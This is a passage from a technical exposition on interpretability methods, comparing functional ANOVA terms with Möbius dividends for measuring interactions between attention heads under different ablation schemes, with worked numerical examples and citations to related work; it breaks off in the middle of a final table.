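Hoyt and Owen varied pixel values instead of switching pixels on and off. ANOVA over activation values does the same inside a network. Its variables are the components' activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. To average over the variables outside S, the analyst keeps the current prompt's activations for the components in S, replaces the others with activations from donor prompts, and averages the result over many donors. This resembles resample ablation, but the variance it explains comes from differences between activations, not from which components are switched on or off.

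Suppose that some output is the product of two independent activations, f = h₁h₂. Products like this are common in transformers. An attention head, for example, multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. Let h₁ have mean 2, h₂ have mean 1, and both have variance 1. Then

h₁h₂ = 2 + (h₁ − 2) + 2(h₂ − 1) + (h₁ − 2)(h₂ − 1).

Each term after the constant averages to zero over its variables, so these are the ANOVA terms. Their variances are 1, 4 and 1. Although the function is just a product, its interaction term accounts for only a sixth of the variance. If both means were 10, that share would fall to 0.5%. Lengerich and colleagues also point out that a product is a pure interaction only if its variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Any other mean turns part of the product into main effects, because multiplying by a variable that stays close to 10 is almost the same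 as multiplying by 10.

The same product can illustrate ANOVA over ablation patterns on a single prompt where h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. Under mean ablation, the output is 6 when both components are intact, 4 when only the first is ablated, 3 when only the second is ablated, and 2 when both are ablated. Under zero ablation, the output is 6 when both are intact and 0 otherwise.

| Analysis of h₁h₂ | Component 1 | Component 2 | Pair |
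|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values, across prompts | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Ablation patterns, one prompt, mean ablation, p = 1/2 | 25.7% | 71.4% | 2.9% |
| Ablation patterns, one prompt, zero ablation, p = 1/2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

All three rows are correct. The first describes why the output differs between prompts, and the other two describe why it differs between ablation patterns on one prompt. The last two differ from each other because zero ablation moves both activations further from their original values than mean ablation does.

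On this prompt, the two kinds of ANOVA give the same value for one term, the interaction, when the ablation is mean ablation. The interaction term over activation values is (3 − 2)(2 − 1) = 1, and the four-run contrast is 2 − 4 − 3 + 6 = 1, which is also the pair's Möbius dividend (the part of its joint effect that neither component accounts for alone). Under zero ablation the contrast is 6. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work out when fixed and averaged replacements give the same terms. If the variables are independent and the function is a sum of products with no variable repeated within a product, averaging the output over donors gives the same result as substituting the mean. This isn't guaranteed for networks with other non-linearities, so mean ablation and donor-averaged resample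 ablation can produce different interactions.

Averaging over prompts can widen the gap between the two analyses. The average of h₁h₂ over all prompts is 2 with nothing ablated, and it is still 2 when either or both components are mean-ablated. An ANOVA on these averages would find no effect of ablation, even though the output has a variance of 6 between prompts, because ablation raises the output on some prompts and lowers it on others, and these changes cancel. The logit difference is less prone to this problem because its sign is defined relative to the right answer on each prompt. Squaring each prompt's coefficients before averaging them also prevents the cancellation, and in this example it gives the pair 4.3% of the variance.

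### What a variance share leaves out

Squaring also removes the sign of an interaction, which distinguishes the pair of heads that back each other up from a hypothetical pair in which one head passes on what the other supplies.

| Heads ablated | Backup pair | Relay pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Head A only | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Head B only | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four-run contrast | −1.7 | +1.7 |

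In the backup pair, either head alone can produce most of the pair's effect, whereas the relay pair needs both heads. Yet at p = 1/2, head A accounts for 40.4% of the variance in both pairs, head B for 33.1% and their interaction for 26.5%.

The shares differ at other values of p, but they still don't reveal the sign of the interaction. With p = 0.1, the interaction accounts for 55.4% of the variance in the backup pair and 4.4% in the relay pair, although the contrasts are equally large. Rare ablations therefore make the interaction look important in the backup pair, while the relay pair looks nearly additive. Reporting the signed contrast next to the share makes it possible to tell the two apart.

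A share also has no units. The backup interaction has a larger share at p = 0.01 than at p = 1/2, but the total variance there is about 770 times smaller. Judging whether an effect is large enough to matter requires its size in logits, which only the unnormalised terms give.

### Interaction terms in a month-counting task

A large variance share doesn't establish that a network uses an interaction, either. Arora, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (September 2026) by removing single ANOVA terms from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts named three months and asked for the month as far from the third as the second is from the first. For January, March and May, the answer is July. They ran all 1,728 combinations of months in each of ten versions of the prompt, which differed in details such as names and dates. The right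 answer was among the model's three most likely tokens 85.4% of the time.

At each of the model's 32 layers, they used ANOVA to decompose the residual stream at the last token, with the three months as the factors. Each term is a vector that depends on one month, two months or all three. To test a term, they subtracted it from the activation at one layer and ran the model from there.

Removing the interaction between the first two months reduced accuracy the most at layers 15 to 17. Removing the three-way interaction reduced accuracy sharply from about layer 18 onward. The interactions between the third month and each of the others also had a clear geometric structure, organised by the distance between the months, but removing them barely changed accuracy. The order of events was similar in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, although the transition was more gradual in the Gemma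 models.

A second experiment kept only the mean and one interaction term. In the later layers, the mean and the three-way term alone gave higher accuracy than the unmodified model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms may interfere with the computation at that stage. They also removed the interaction between the first two months at layer 15 and recomputed the decomposition at every later layer. The three-way interaction then failed to rise at layer 18 as it normally does, which is good evidence that the model builds the later term from the earlier one.

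The factors in this study are the months in the prompt, whereas the factors in an ablation experiment are switches on network components. An interaction between two months means that an activation carries information about their combination, such as the distance from January to March, which a single attention head could produce. An interaction between two heads can occur on a single prompt. The study therefore locates the layers at which the model uses information about combinations of months, but it doesn't identify the components that compute this information or show whether they interact. The number of prompts also grows faster than the number of ablation patterns. A fourth month would require 20,736 prompts for each version, while a fourth component would only double the patterns from eight to sixteen.

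## When ANOVA terms equal Möbius dividends

Functional ANOVA defines an interaction by averaging over ablation patterns. Möbius dividends define one without averaging, relative to a single starting state such as the intact model. The dividend of a set of components is the part of the set's joint effect that its smaller subsets don't account for. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi's 1963 work on cooperative games. Dividends and ANOVA terms both rewrite the same 2^k responses without losing information, but two attention heads can interact under one definition and not the other.

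### Dividends from a fixed starting state

The starting state is called the anchor. If the anchor is the intact model, the dividend of a set S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) Y(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself,

where |S| is the number of components in S. For a single component this is the effect of ablating it alone, and for a pair it is the four-run contrast. For three heads it is

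m(ABC) = Y(ABC) − Y(AB) − Y(AC) − Y(BC) + Y(A) + Y(B) + Y(C) − Y(∅).

The alternating signs follow the inclusion-exclusion rule, which corrects for overlaps between subsets. The response to a pattern is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, including the empty set.

In the three-head example that illustrated Yates's algorithm, the dividends are the single effects, pair contrasts and three-way contrast measured from the intact model. Adding them to the intact model's response of 3.0 gives 1.0, the response when all three heads are ablated.

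The same idea works for variables with many levels or continuous values. The analyst chooses an anchor value c for each variable and defines the term for S as

f_S = f(variables in S as given, all others at c) − Σ f_T, summed over all smaller subsets T of S.

This is the anchored decomposition. It differs from functional ANOVA only in fixing the other variables at chosen values instead of averaging over them. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, trace it back at least to Sobol' in 1969 and note that chemists call it cut-HDMR, for high-dimensional model representation. A term is zero whenever any of its variables is at its anchor value. The variables don't have to be independent or even random, as long as the function is defined for every mixture of given and anchor values. For on/off switches anchored at the intact model, the term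 for S is m(S) if every component in S is ablated and zero otherwise.

What counts as an interaction depends on the anchor. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use the product x₁x₂ to ask what sort of function is a pure interaction. When both anchors are zero, the product is a pure interaction because it stays at zero when only one variable moves. When the anchors are 2 and 1, it has a constant, two main effects and a smaller interaction. They show that, under modest assumptions, there is only one full account of the interactions for a given anchor. ANOVA terms are also unique for a given distribution, so we can't use uniqueness to choose between the two accounts.

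### One recipe with different averages

Anchored and ANOVA decompositions are special cases of a general formula that Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010) give in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*. The formula requires an operation P_j for each variable j that removes a function's dependence on that variable and leaves a function unchanged if it never depended on it. The operations must commute, so that removing variable 1 and then variable 2 gives the same result as the reverse. Mathematicians call them commuting projections. In the notation of Goda (2018), in *On the separability of multivariate functions*, the term for S is

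f_S = [Π (I − P_j) over all j in S] [Π P_j over all j outside S] f,

where I leaves a function unchanged. In words, remove every variable outside S, and then, for each variable in S, keep only the part that P_j would remove. The terms add up to f because I = P_j + (I − P_j) for every variable, and multiplying out these k sums gives one product for each subset.

In the anchored decomposition, P_j sets variable j to its anchor value. In functional ANOVA, P_j averages over variable j. For a component that is ablated with probability p, this average is

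P_j Y = (1 − p) × (Y with j intact) + p × (Y with j ablated).

Setting p = 0 gives the decomposition anchored at the intact model, and setting p = 1 gives the one anchored at the fully ablated model. Values of p between 0 and 1 give ANOVA decompositions over ablation patterns.

For the invented pair of heads, the recipe gives head A the same coefficient as in the previous section, −0.2 − 1.7p, which equals A's dividend of −0.2 when p = 0.

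Kuo and colleagues also prove that these decompositions are minimal. If f can be written as a sum in which no term depends on all the variables in S, then every decomposition that follows the recipe has zero terms for S and for every set that contains S. The decompositions therefore agree on whether any interaction involves all the members of S, though they may disagree on whether it belongs to S itself or to a larger set.

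Goda uses the recipe to test whether groups of variables interact at all. For ablations anchored at the intact model, a group U has no interactions with the remaining components exactly when

Y(A) + Y(∅) = Y(the part of A inside U) + Y(the part of A outside U)

for every pattern A. Checking only a few patterns isn't enough. In the three-head example, let U contain only head C. The equation holds when A and C are ablated (1.2 + 3.0 = 1.4 + 2.8) and when B and C are ablated (1.3 + 3.0 = 1.4 + 2.9). When all three are ablated, the left side is 4.0 and the right side is 2.4. An analyst who tested head C against each of the others separately would have missed this interaction.

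### Converting dividends into ANOVA terms

In terms of the 0/1 switches zᵢ, with the intact model as the anchor, the response is

Y = Σ m(T) Π zᵢ, summed over all sets T, with each product over the components in T.

Now write each zᵢ as p + (zᵢ − p) and multiply out. Each product over T becomes a sum with one piece for every subset S of T. In that piece, the components in S contribute the factors (zᵢ − p), and the other |T| − |S| components each contribute a factor of p. Collecting the pieces that share the same S gives

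Y = Σ c_S(p) Π (zᵢ − p), summed over all sets S, with each product over the components in S,

where

c_S(p) = Σ p^(|T|−|S|) m(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

Every product of centred switches averages to zero over each switch in it, so these products are the ANOVA terms. The coefficient c_S(p) is the expected contrast for S when each other component is ablated with probability p. A larger set T containing S affects this contrast only if all its members outside S are ablated, which happens with probability p^(|T|−|S|).

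At p = 1/2, each centred switch is half of the −1/+1 code from the factorial analysis, so the coefficient on those codes is

β_S = c_S(1/2) / 2^|S| = Σ 2^(−|T|) m(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

For heads A and B in the three-head example, this is −1.7/4 + 1.6/8 = −0.225, half the −0.45 from Yates's algorithm, which uses a different scale. The table shows how all the coefficients change with p.

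| Set S | c_S(0), the dividend | c_S(1/2) | c_S(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −0.65 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.55 | −0.2 |
| C | −1.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| AB | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| AC | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| BC | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| ABC | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Heads A and C don't interact when p = 0 but interact strongly when p = 1. With head B intact, ablating A lowers performance by 0.2 whether or not C is ablated. With B ablated, ablating A lowers performance by 1.9 if C is intact and by 0.3 if it isn't. The anchored decomposition assigns this whole difference to the triple of A, B and C, while ANOVA assigns part of it to the pair of A and C.

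The conversion also works in reverse:

m(S) = Σ (−p)^(|T|−|S|) c_T(p), summed over all sets T that contain S.

In *Equivalence of Weighted Anchored and ANOVA Spaces of Functions with Mixed Smoothness*, Gnewuch, Hefter and colleagues (2016) derive a counterpart for continuous variables. It is also an alternating sum over larger sets, but with integrals in place of the powers of p.

Switching anchors can reverse the sign of an effect. In an example from Fumagalli and colleagues, a language model scores the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", and the variables are the sentence's words. Adding "but" lowers the score when all the other words are absent and raises it when they are all present.

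### Conditions for agreement

The conversion formula implies three conditions under which an ANOVA coefficient equals the corresponding dividend.

- The ablation probability approaches zero. Every power of p then vanishes except p⁰ = 1, which leaves only m(S).
- S contains every component in the experiment. No larger set exists, so c_S(p) = m(S) for every p.
- No larger set that contains S has a nonzero dividend. The sum again has only one term, for every p.

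Outside these conditions, ANOVA terms and Möbius dividends can still coincide if the dividends of larger sets cancel at a particular p. How small p must be for the first condition depends on how many larger sets there are. Suppose a head has a pair dividend of −0.1 with each of the 25 other heads in the IOI circuit. At p = 0.05, these pairs alone would shift the head's main-effect coefficient by −0.125, which is larger in magnitude than any single pair dividend.

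When p approaches zero, the ANOVA terms themselves approach the anchored terms. Under the other two conditions, the coefficients agree but the terms' values differ, because ANOVA multiplies the coefficient by centred switches. The invented pair meets the second condition because its two heads are the only components in the experiment.

| Heads ablated | Anchored pair term | ANOVA pair term, p = 1/2 |
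|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.425 |
| A only | 0 | +0.425 |
| B only | 0 | +0.425 |
| Both | −1.7 | −0.425 |

Both columns come from a coefficient of −1.7. An analyst who compared a dividend from one paper with a term's value from another would see a fourfold difference where there is none. For a set of five components, the factor would be 32.

### The identity for replacement activations

ANOVA terms computed over activation values also equal dividends, by a separate identity that is exact and doesn't involve p. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this identity for a model's input features, and it applies equally to activations. For a given prompt, v(S) is the average output when the components in S keep their activations from that prompt and all the others receive activations from donor prompts. The ANOVA term for S at this prompt is v(S) minus the ANOVA terms for all proper subsets of S,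 and the dividend of S is v(S) minus the dividends of those same subsets. Both calculations start from v(∅) and follow the same rule, so they give the same number for every set.

The previous section's product of two independent activations can serve as a check. The activations have means of 2 and 1, and values of 3 and 2 on the chosen prompt.

| Components that keep their activations | v | Dividend | ANOVA term |
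|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | Mean = 2 |
| First only | 3 | 1 | h₁ − 2 = 1 |
| Second only | 4 | 2 | 2(h₂ − 1) = 2 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | (h₁ − 2)(h₂ − 1) = 1 |

The anchor in this identity is the state in which every component has a replacement activation. Starting from the intact prompt instead gives single effects of −2 and −3, which don't match the main effects of the activation ANOVA even after reversing their signs. The standard ablation sweep therefore doesn't estimate those main effects. Estimating them requires replacing every component's activation and then restoring one component at a time.

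The identity also depends on averaging over donors. With a single donor, v gives the decomposition anchored at that donor's activations. Because dividends are sums and differences of responses, an analyst can compute them for each donor and average the results. This takes 2^k runs per donor, but it shows how much an interaction depends on the donor.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove a related theorem about V(S), the variance of v(S) across prompts (the closed Sobol' index of S before normalisation). If the activations are independent, the dividend of V for a set equals the variance of that set's ANOVA term. In the product example, V is 1 for the first component, 4 for the second and 6 for both, so the pair's dividend is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, which is the variance of the interaction term.

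The inputs must be independent, because otherwise covariances between the ANOVA terms enter the dividends and can make them negative. This happened when Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a tree-based model of California house prices. Latitude and longitude each had a large dividend, but their pair had a negative one, which can't be a variance. They interpret the negative dividend as redundancy between the two features. In the same analysis, median income had almost no individual dividend but interacted strongly with location.

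### Three interchangeable heads

Suppose that any one of three heads can do a job by itself. The logit difference is 3 unless all three are ablated, in which case it is 0:

Y = 3 − 3z₁z₂z₃.

Relative to the intact model, which is the anchor, ablating one or two heads changes nothing, so the dividends for single heads and pairs are all zero and the triple's dividend is −3.

The analyst starts from the fully ablated anchor and restores heads. Restoring any one head raises the logit difference from 0 to 3, so each single dividend is 3. Restoring any two heads also gives 3, not the 6 that their single dividends add up to, so each pair's dividend is −3. Restoring all three heads gives 3 as well. The single dividends add up to 9 and the pair dividends to −9, so the triple's dividend is 3. In general, a set's dividend for restoration equals c_S(1) when the set has an even number of components and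 −c_S(1) when it has an odd number.

At p = 1/2, only the triple contributes to the conversion formula, and it contributes −3/8 to every coefficient.

| Term | Dividend, intact anchor | Dividend, fully ablated anchor | β at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single head | 0 | 3 | −3/8 |
| Each pair | 0 | −3 | −3/8 |
| All three heads | −3 | 3 | −3/8 |

Each of the three heads can do the whole job alone, but the intact-anchor column by itself could suggest that they jointly compute something none of them can compute alone. Redundancy appears as a high-order dividend when ablation effects are measured from the intact model, and distinguishing it from joint computation requires runs near full ablation.

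The intact anchor also makes redundancy hard to find. An analyst who tested every pair of heads would find nothing among these three, and would have to ablate exactly the right triple. ANOVA at p = 1/2 gives each head a main effect of −0.75, because the other two heads are both ablated in a quarter of the patterns, and ablating the remaining one then causes a drop of 3. However, the variance shares depend heavily on p.

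| Ablation probability p | Three main effects | Three pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

At p = 0.9, the network looks almost additive, as the backup pair did in the previous section.

### Does the baseline matter?

Researchers who study survey experiments have criticised four-run contrasts for depending on a baseline. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, re-analysed an experiment in which 544 Ugandans chose between hypothetical presidential candidates who differed in ethnicity, political record, platform and university degree. Political record had seven levels, such as a village politician with a good record or a businessman without one, and none was a natural baseline. Any contrast involving a baseline level is zero by construction, so choosing another baseline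 changes which combinations appear to interact and how their interactions compare.

Their alternative, the average marginal interaction effect, subtracts the factors' averaged main effects from the effect of a combination. Each interaction effect equals an ANOVA interaction term at the combination of interest minus the same term at the baseline, so the difference between two interaction effects doesn't depend on the baseline.

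The invented pair of heads has the same baseline problem. With the intact model as the baseline, the interaction is −1.7 when both heads are ablated and zero when neither is. With the fully ablated model as the baseline, those two values swap. The ANOVA term at p = 1/2 is −0.425 whether both heads are ablated or neither is.

This argument is weaker for ablations than for surveys, because the intact model is a natural baseline. People use it, and researchers want to explain its behaviour. The fully ablated state is a less natural baseline, because it depends on the type of ablation.

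The proposed replacement can also mislead when a factor has only two levels. At p = 1/2, the main effects of the invented heads are −1.05 and −0.95, which add up to their joint effect of −2.0. The average marginal interaction effect of ablating both is therefore zero, even though the two heads back each other up. The interaction appears only in the other ablation patterns, such as ablating A alone, where it is +0.85. Egami and Imai prove that all the average marginal interaction effects are zero if and only if all the contrasts are zero, so a test has to consider every combination.

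Averaging over ablations replaces the choice of an anchor with the choice of p. Egami and Imai acknowledge that their measure depends critically on how often each treatment occurs, and they suggest matching those frequencies to a target population, such as real political candidates. Ablated networks have no such population, so the analyst must choose p without one.

### The same debate in genetics

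Geneticists face nearly the same problem with interactions between mutations, which they call epistasis. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) compares two ways of measuring it. Biochemists usually start from the wild type, the unmutated form of a protein, and compare it with single and multiple mutants. Their measure is a Möbius dividend with the wild type as the anchor. Background-averaged epistasis instead averages each contrast over all possible states of the other positions, which gives c_S(1/2).

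Poelwijk and colleagues show that the wild-type measure and the averaged measure are both weighted versions of the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which Yates's algorithm computes. They liken the wild-type measure to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near one point, and the averaged measure to a Fourier expansion, which describes the function as a whole. As with ablations, a full regression on 0/1 codes gives the wild-type measure and one on −1/+1 codes gives the averaged measure, up to scaling.

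They argue that background-averaged epistasis may be the most informative measure of how a biological system is organised, because it can separate general effects from peculiarities of one protein. They also call the choice of genotypes to average over a key issue. The argument for averaging is stronger in genetics than in interpretability. Evolution produces many variants of a protein, so a mutation's effect in other backgrounds matters in nature, whereas ablated networks exist only in experiments.

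### Matching the description to the question

Dividends from the intact anchor suit questions about how the working model fails when someone removes a few specific components. They also take few runs when the sets are small, because a pair's dividend takes four runs however many other components the network has. All the single and pair dividends among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit take 352 runs. Dividends from the fully ablated anchor suit questions about which components are sufficient to produce a behaviour. ANOVA suits finding components that matter somewhere among many ablation patterns and predicting responses to untested patterns.

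The earlier objection that main effects mostly describe a badly damaged network applies to ANOVA at p = 1/2 in general. Lowering p weakens the objection but makes redundancy harder to detect. At p = 0.05, the three interchangeable heads are ablated together in only one pattern in 8,000, and each head's main-effect coefficient shrinks from −0.75 to −0.0075.

An analyst who has run the full factorial does not need to choose a single p. The coefficient c_S(p) is a polynomial in p computed from the dividends, so the same runs give its value for every p. For the interchangeable heads, the coefficients are −3p² for each head, −3p for each pair and −3 for the triple. A plot of these curves would show that each head is dispensable in the intact model and becomes important as the others are ablated.

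Another option, from game theory, is to average over p. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) studies players who join a coalition independently with given probabilities. If we treat ablated components as the players who have joined, its interaction index corresponds to c_S(p). If each player has a separate unknown probability, averaging the index over those probabilities gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is c_S(1/2). If the players share one unknown probability, averaging gives the Shapley interaction index, which weights the dividend of each larger set T by 1/(|T| − |S| + 1).

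The shared-probability average gives each of the three interchangeable heads −1, and these values add up to the joint effect of −3. At p = 1/2, each head gets −0.75, and the total is only −2.25. Total ignorance about each component's state is a reason to choose p = 1/2, but a weak one here, because the analyst knows that every component is intact in the deployed model.

The measures give different predictions once the analyst drops the high-order terms. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) derives the weighted index from the best least-squares approximation that uses only certain interactions. Truncated ANOVA is that approximation when the least-squares weights come from independent ablation probabilities. The table compares predictions for the interchangeable heads when each method keeps all terms up to pairs.

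| Heads ablated | Actual response | Intact anchor | Fully ablated anchor | ANOVA, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.625 |
| Any one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.375 |
| Any two | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.625 |
| All three | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Mean squared error over the eight patterns | – | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.141 |

ANOVA has one eighth the error of either anchored version. *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions* (Rahman, 2013) derives bounds on the expected error of truncated anchored decompositions when the anchor is random. In the simplest case, where only the constant term is kept, using the response to a randomly drawn ablation pattern as the constant gives an expected squared error of twice the variance of the response. Using the mean, as ANOVA does, gives an expected squared error equal to the variance.

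ANOVA lowers the average error by spreading small errors across every ablation pattern, including the intact model. The version anchored at the intact model is exact when at most two heads are ablated but fails completely when all three are. The anchored version is better for studying what one or two ablations do to the deployed model, but ANOVA is better for finding backups.

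## When component activations are correlated

Heads that do similar work tend to have large outputs on the same prompts, so their activations are correlated. This correlation affects the choice of replacement values for ablated components, and it affects any ANOVA over activation values, which averages over the activations themselves. It doesn't affect an ANOVA over ablation patterns on one prompt once the analyst has fixed the replacement values, because the analyst sets the ablation switches independently.

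The zero averages, orthogonality and variance split of the ANOVA terms depend on the component activations being independent. Möbius inversion still works when they are correlated, because the dividends add up to the intact output whatever rule supplies the replacement activations.

Even for a function with no interactions, the variances of the terms can fail to add up to the total variance. Suppose one head adds 2x to the logit difference and another subtracts y, where x and y each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover that respond to the same name might behave like this. The two terms have variances of 4 and 1, but 2x − y has a variance of only 4 + 1 − 3.6 = 1.4, because their contributions mostly cancel.

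### Choosing a replacement

The table shows which correlations survive under different kinds of ablation.

| Replacement | Correlation among ablated components | Correlation between ablated and intact components |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, such as zero or the mean | None left, as the values are constant | Broken |
| One donor prompt for all ablated components | Kept | Broken |
| A separate donor for each component | Broken | Broken |
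| Conditional draw | Kept | Kept |
| Optimised constant | None left, as the values are constant | Broken |

When two ablated heads take their replacement activations from the same donor prompt, those activations did occur together, though they may not match the activations of the intact heads. Using a separate donor for each head can produce pairs that hardly ever occur on real prompts. For example, if two activations are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, the pair (3, −3) is about 7,000 times rarer on real prompts than under separate draws.

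A conditional draw takes the replacement from prompts on which the intact components have roughly their current activations. This keeps the combination of activations realistic, but it can assign an effect to a component that doesn't influence the output. Suppose the output is x, and a second activation y has a correlation of 0.5 with x but no effect on the output. If x is replaced and y is left intact, the conditional draws for x average 0.5y. The correlation alone therefore gives the second component a main effect of 0.5y and the pair an interaction of x − x − 0.5y + 0 = −0.5y.

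Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the prompt, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean and ordinary resample ablation are total. Ablation is partial if the replacement is a conditional draw or comes from a donor matched to the prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.

In "Optimal Ablation for Interpretability", Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either because the replacement resembles the activation for some other prompt or because it conflicts with the intact components. To minimise spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average over prompts, and they find this constant by gradient descent.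 In principle, no total ablation (one whose replacement is independent of the prompt) can do less damage, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

On the IOI task, the loss from the optimised constant for the median head or MLP layer was 33.0% of that from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the additional damage from these three methods to spoofing. They acknowledge that an optimised constant may trigger mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, in which case a small loss could understate a component's usual role.

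Optimised constants further complicate estimating interactions, because the best constant for head A alone may not be the best one when head B is also ablated. Re-optimising for every ablation pattern changes the treatment between runs, so the four-run contrast mixes the interaction with the effect of changing the constants. Using the same constant for each component in every run avoids this, but allows more spoofing in the joint runs.

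### Activations outside their usual range

Breaking a correlation can create combinations of activations that the network never produces by itself. Statisticians have raised this objection to permutation importance, which scores an input feature by shuffling its values across the data and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses gender means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

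Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five were correlated. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, the permutation scores of random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and frequently above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The scores of linear models kept the correct order. Hooker and Mentch trace the error to extrapolation. In a simpler example, a random forest had learned the function well only where it had data, and many of the shuffled points lay outside that region.

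*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats Hooker's test with less uniform results. Correlation raised the scores of the correlated features in random forests, but in neural networks their scores stayed close to those for independent features. Restricting the permutations gave lower scores. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the type of model and how it extrapolates, so these simulations don't show how large it is in a transformer.

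The objection also applies differently when the network itself is the object of study. Hooker and Mentch worry that a fitted model misrepresents the true relationship where data are sparse. A transformer's output under an odd combination of activations is a fact about that transformer, but it may be weak evidence of how the transformer processes ordinary prompts. One of Hooker and Mentch's remedies, refitting the model without the feature, would produce a different network. Li and Janson consider training with dropout, which would adapt the network to zeroed components, but they expect this to spread each computation over more components and make the network harder to interpret.

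*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) provides more direct evidence, finding that, across a wide range of intervention methods, the altered activations often left the network's natural distribution. The paper also cites patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Such departures can be harmless or pernicious, depending on how the rest of the network responds. Replacing one of two correlated activations, for example, may move the pair to an unnatural point without changing the network's behaviour.

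Li and Janson similarly argue that nearly any intervention on an internal component is out of distribution, because the components' values nearly determine one another. An unnatural replacement does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, but even a natural one can distort their output by carrying information from a different prompt. A large four-run contrast could therefore reflect how two heads work together on real prompts, or how later layers respond to a combination of values they never otherwise receive.

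### Joint and separate draws

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, use the difference between shared and separate donors to measure interactions. Let f(x, y) be the output when two components have activations x and y, with everything else fixed. Resample ablation gives four averages:

- R₁, when component 1 takes a donor's activation and component 2 keeps its own.
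- R₂, when component 2 takes a donor's activation and component 1 keeps its own.
- J, when both take their activations from the same donor (a joint draw).
- D, when they take them from different donors (separate draws).

The generalized covariance is

K = J − D.

For f = xy, this is the ordinary covariance. For other functions, it measures how much the average output depends on which values of x and y occur together. It is zero if the activations are independent or if f is the sum of a function of x and a function of y.

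Three components can share donors in five ways. All three can have separate donors, any one of the three pairs can share a donor, or all three can share one. The generalized cumulant decomposition writes the mean output as a sum of five terms, one for each arrangement. The three-way term is

K₁₂₃ = J₁₂₃ − J₁₂ − J₁₃ − J₂₃ + 2D,

where J₁₂ is the average when components 1 and 2 share a donor and component 3 has its own, and D now uses three separate donors. For example, let x and y be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let z = xy. The product xyz is always 1 when all three values come from one donor, but it averages zero under the other four arrangements. The three-way term is therefore 1 and the rest are zero.

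Measuring every term soon becomes impractical. Ten components have 1,024 ablation patterns but 115,975 ways to share donors.

The generalized Wick decomposition explains the output on a single prompt instead of the mean:

f = J + (R₂ − D) + (R₁ − D) + W, where W = f − R₁ − R₂ + 2D − J.

Only component 1 keeps its activation in R₂, so R₂ − D is the main effect of component 1. Likewise, R₁ − D is the main effect of component 2. The remainder W is the generalized Wick product, which MacLeod and colleagues propose as the interaction term for resample ablation. W averages to zero over joint draws of x and y. If the output is the product xy, W equals (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) minus the covariance of x and y, so it is positive when the product of the two deviations is larger on this prompt than on average.

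The four-run contrast equals W + K if the joint ablation uses separate donors and W + 2K if it uses one donor, where K is a constant. When f depends on the prompt only through x and y, W averages to zero over prompts, so the average contrast is K with separate donors and 2K with one. K is zero for independent activations, which is why averaging over prompts hid the interaction in the earlier product example.

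Logit differences are more complicated because the right answer also changes between prompts, so f depends on the prompt as well as on x and y. If the activations are correlated with the right answer, W may not average to zero over prompts, and the average contrast may not equal K or 2K.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest that the original IOI experiments found something like a large generalized covariance between the inputs to the Name Movers and those to the backup heads. The match to a covariance is loose, since they describe those experiments as resampling one input and knocking out the other. MacLeod and colleagues also hope to use interaction terms to detect anomalies in deployed models. If the main effects shift on a new input, a new interaction would be a sign that the model's behaviour has changed qualitatively.

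### One product, five interactions

The choice of replacement affects the interaction even for a simple function. Let x and y be standard normal activations with correlation ρ, and let f = xy. The table gives the interaction under five definitions, its value on a prompt where x = 2 and y = 1, and its average over prompts. Both numerical columns use ρ = 0.5.

| Definition | Interaction term | Value at x = 2, y = 1 | Average over prompts |
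|---|---|---|---|
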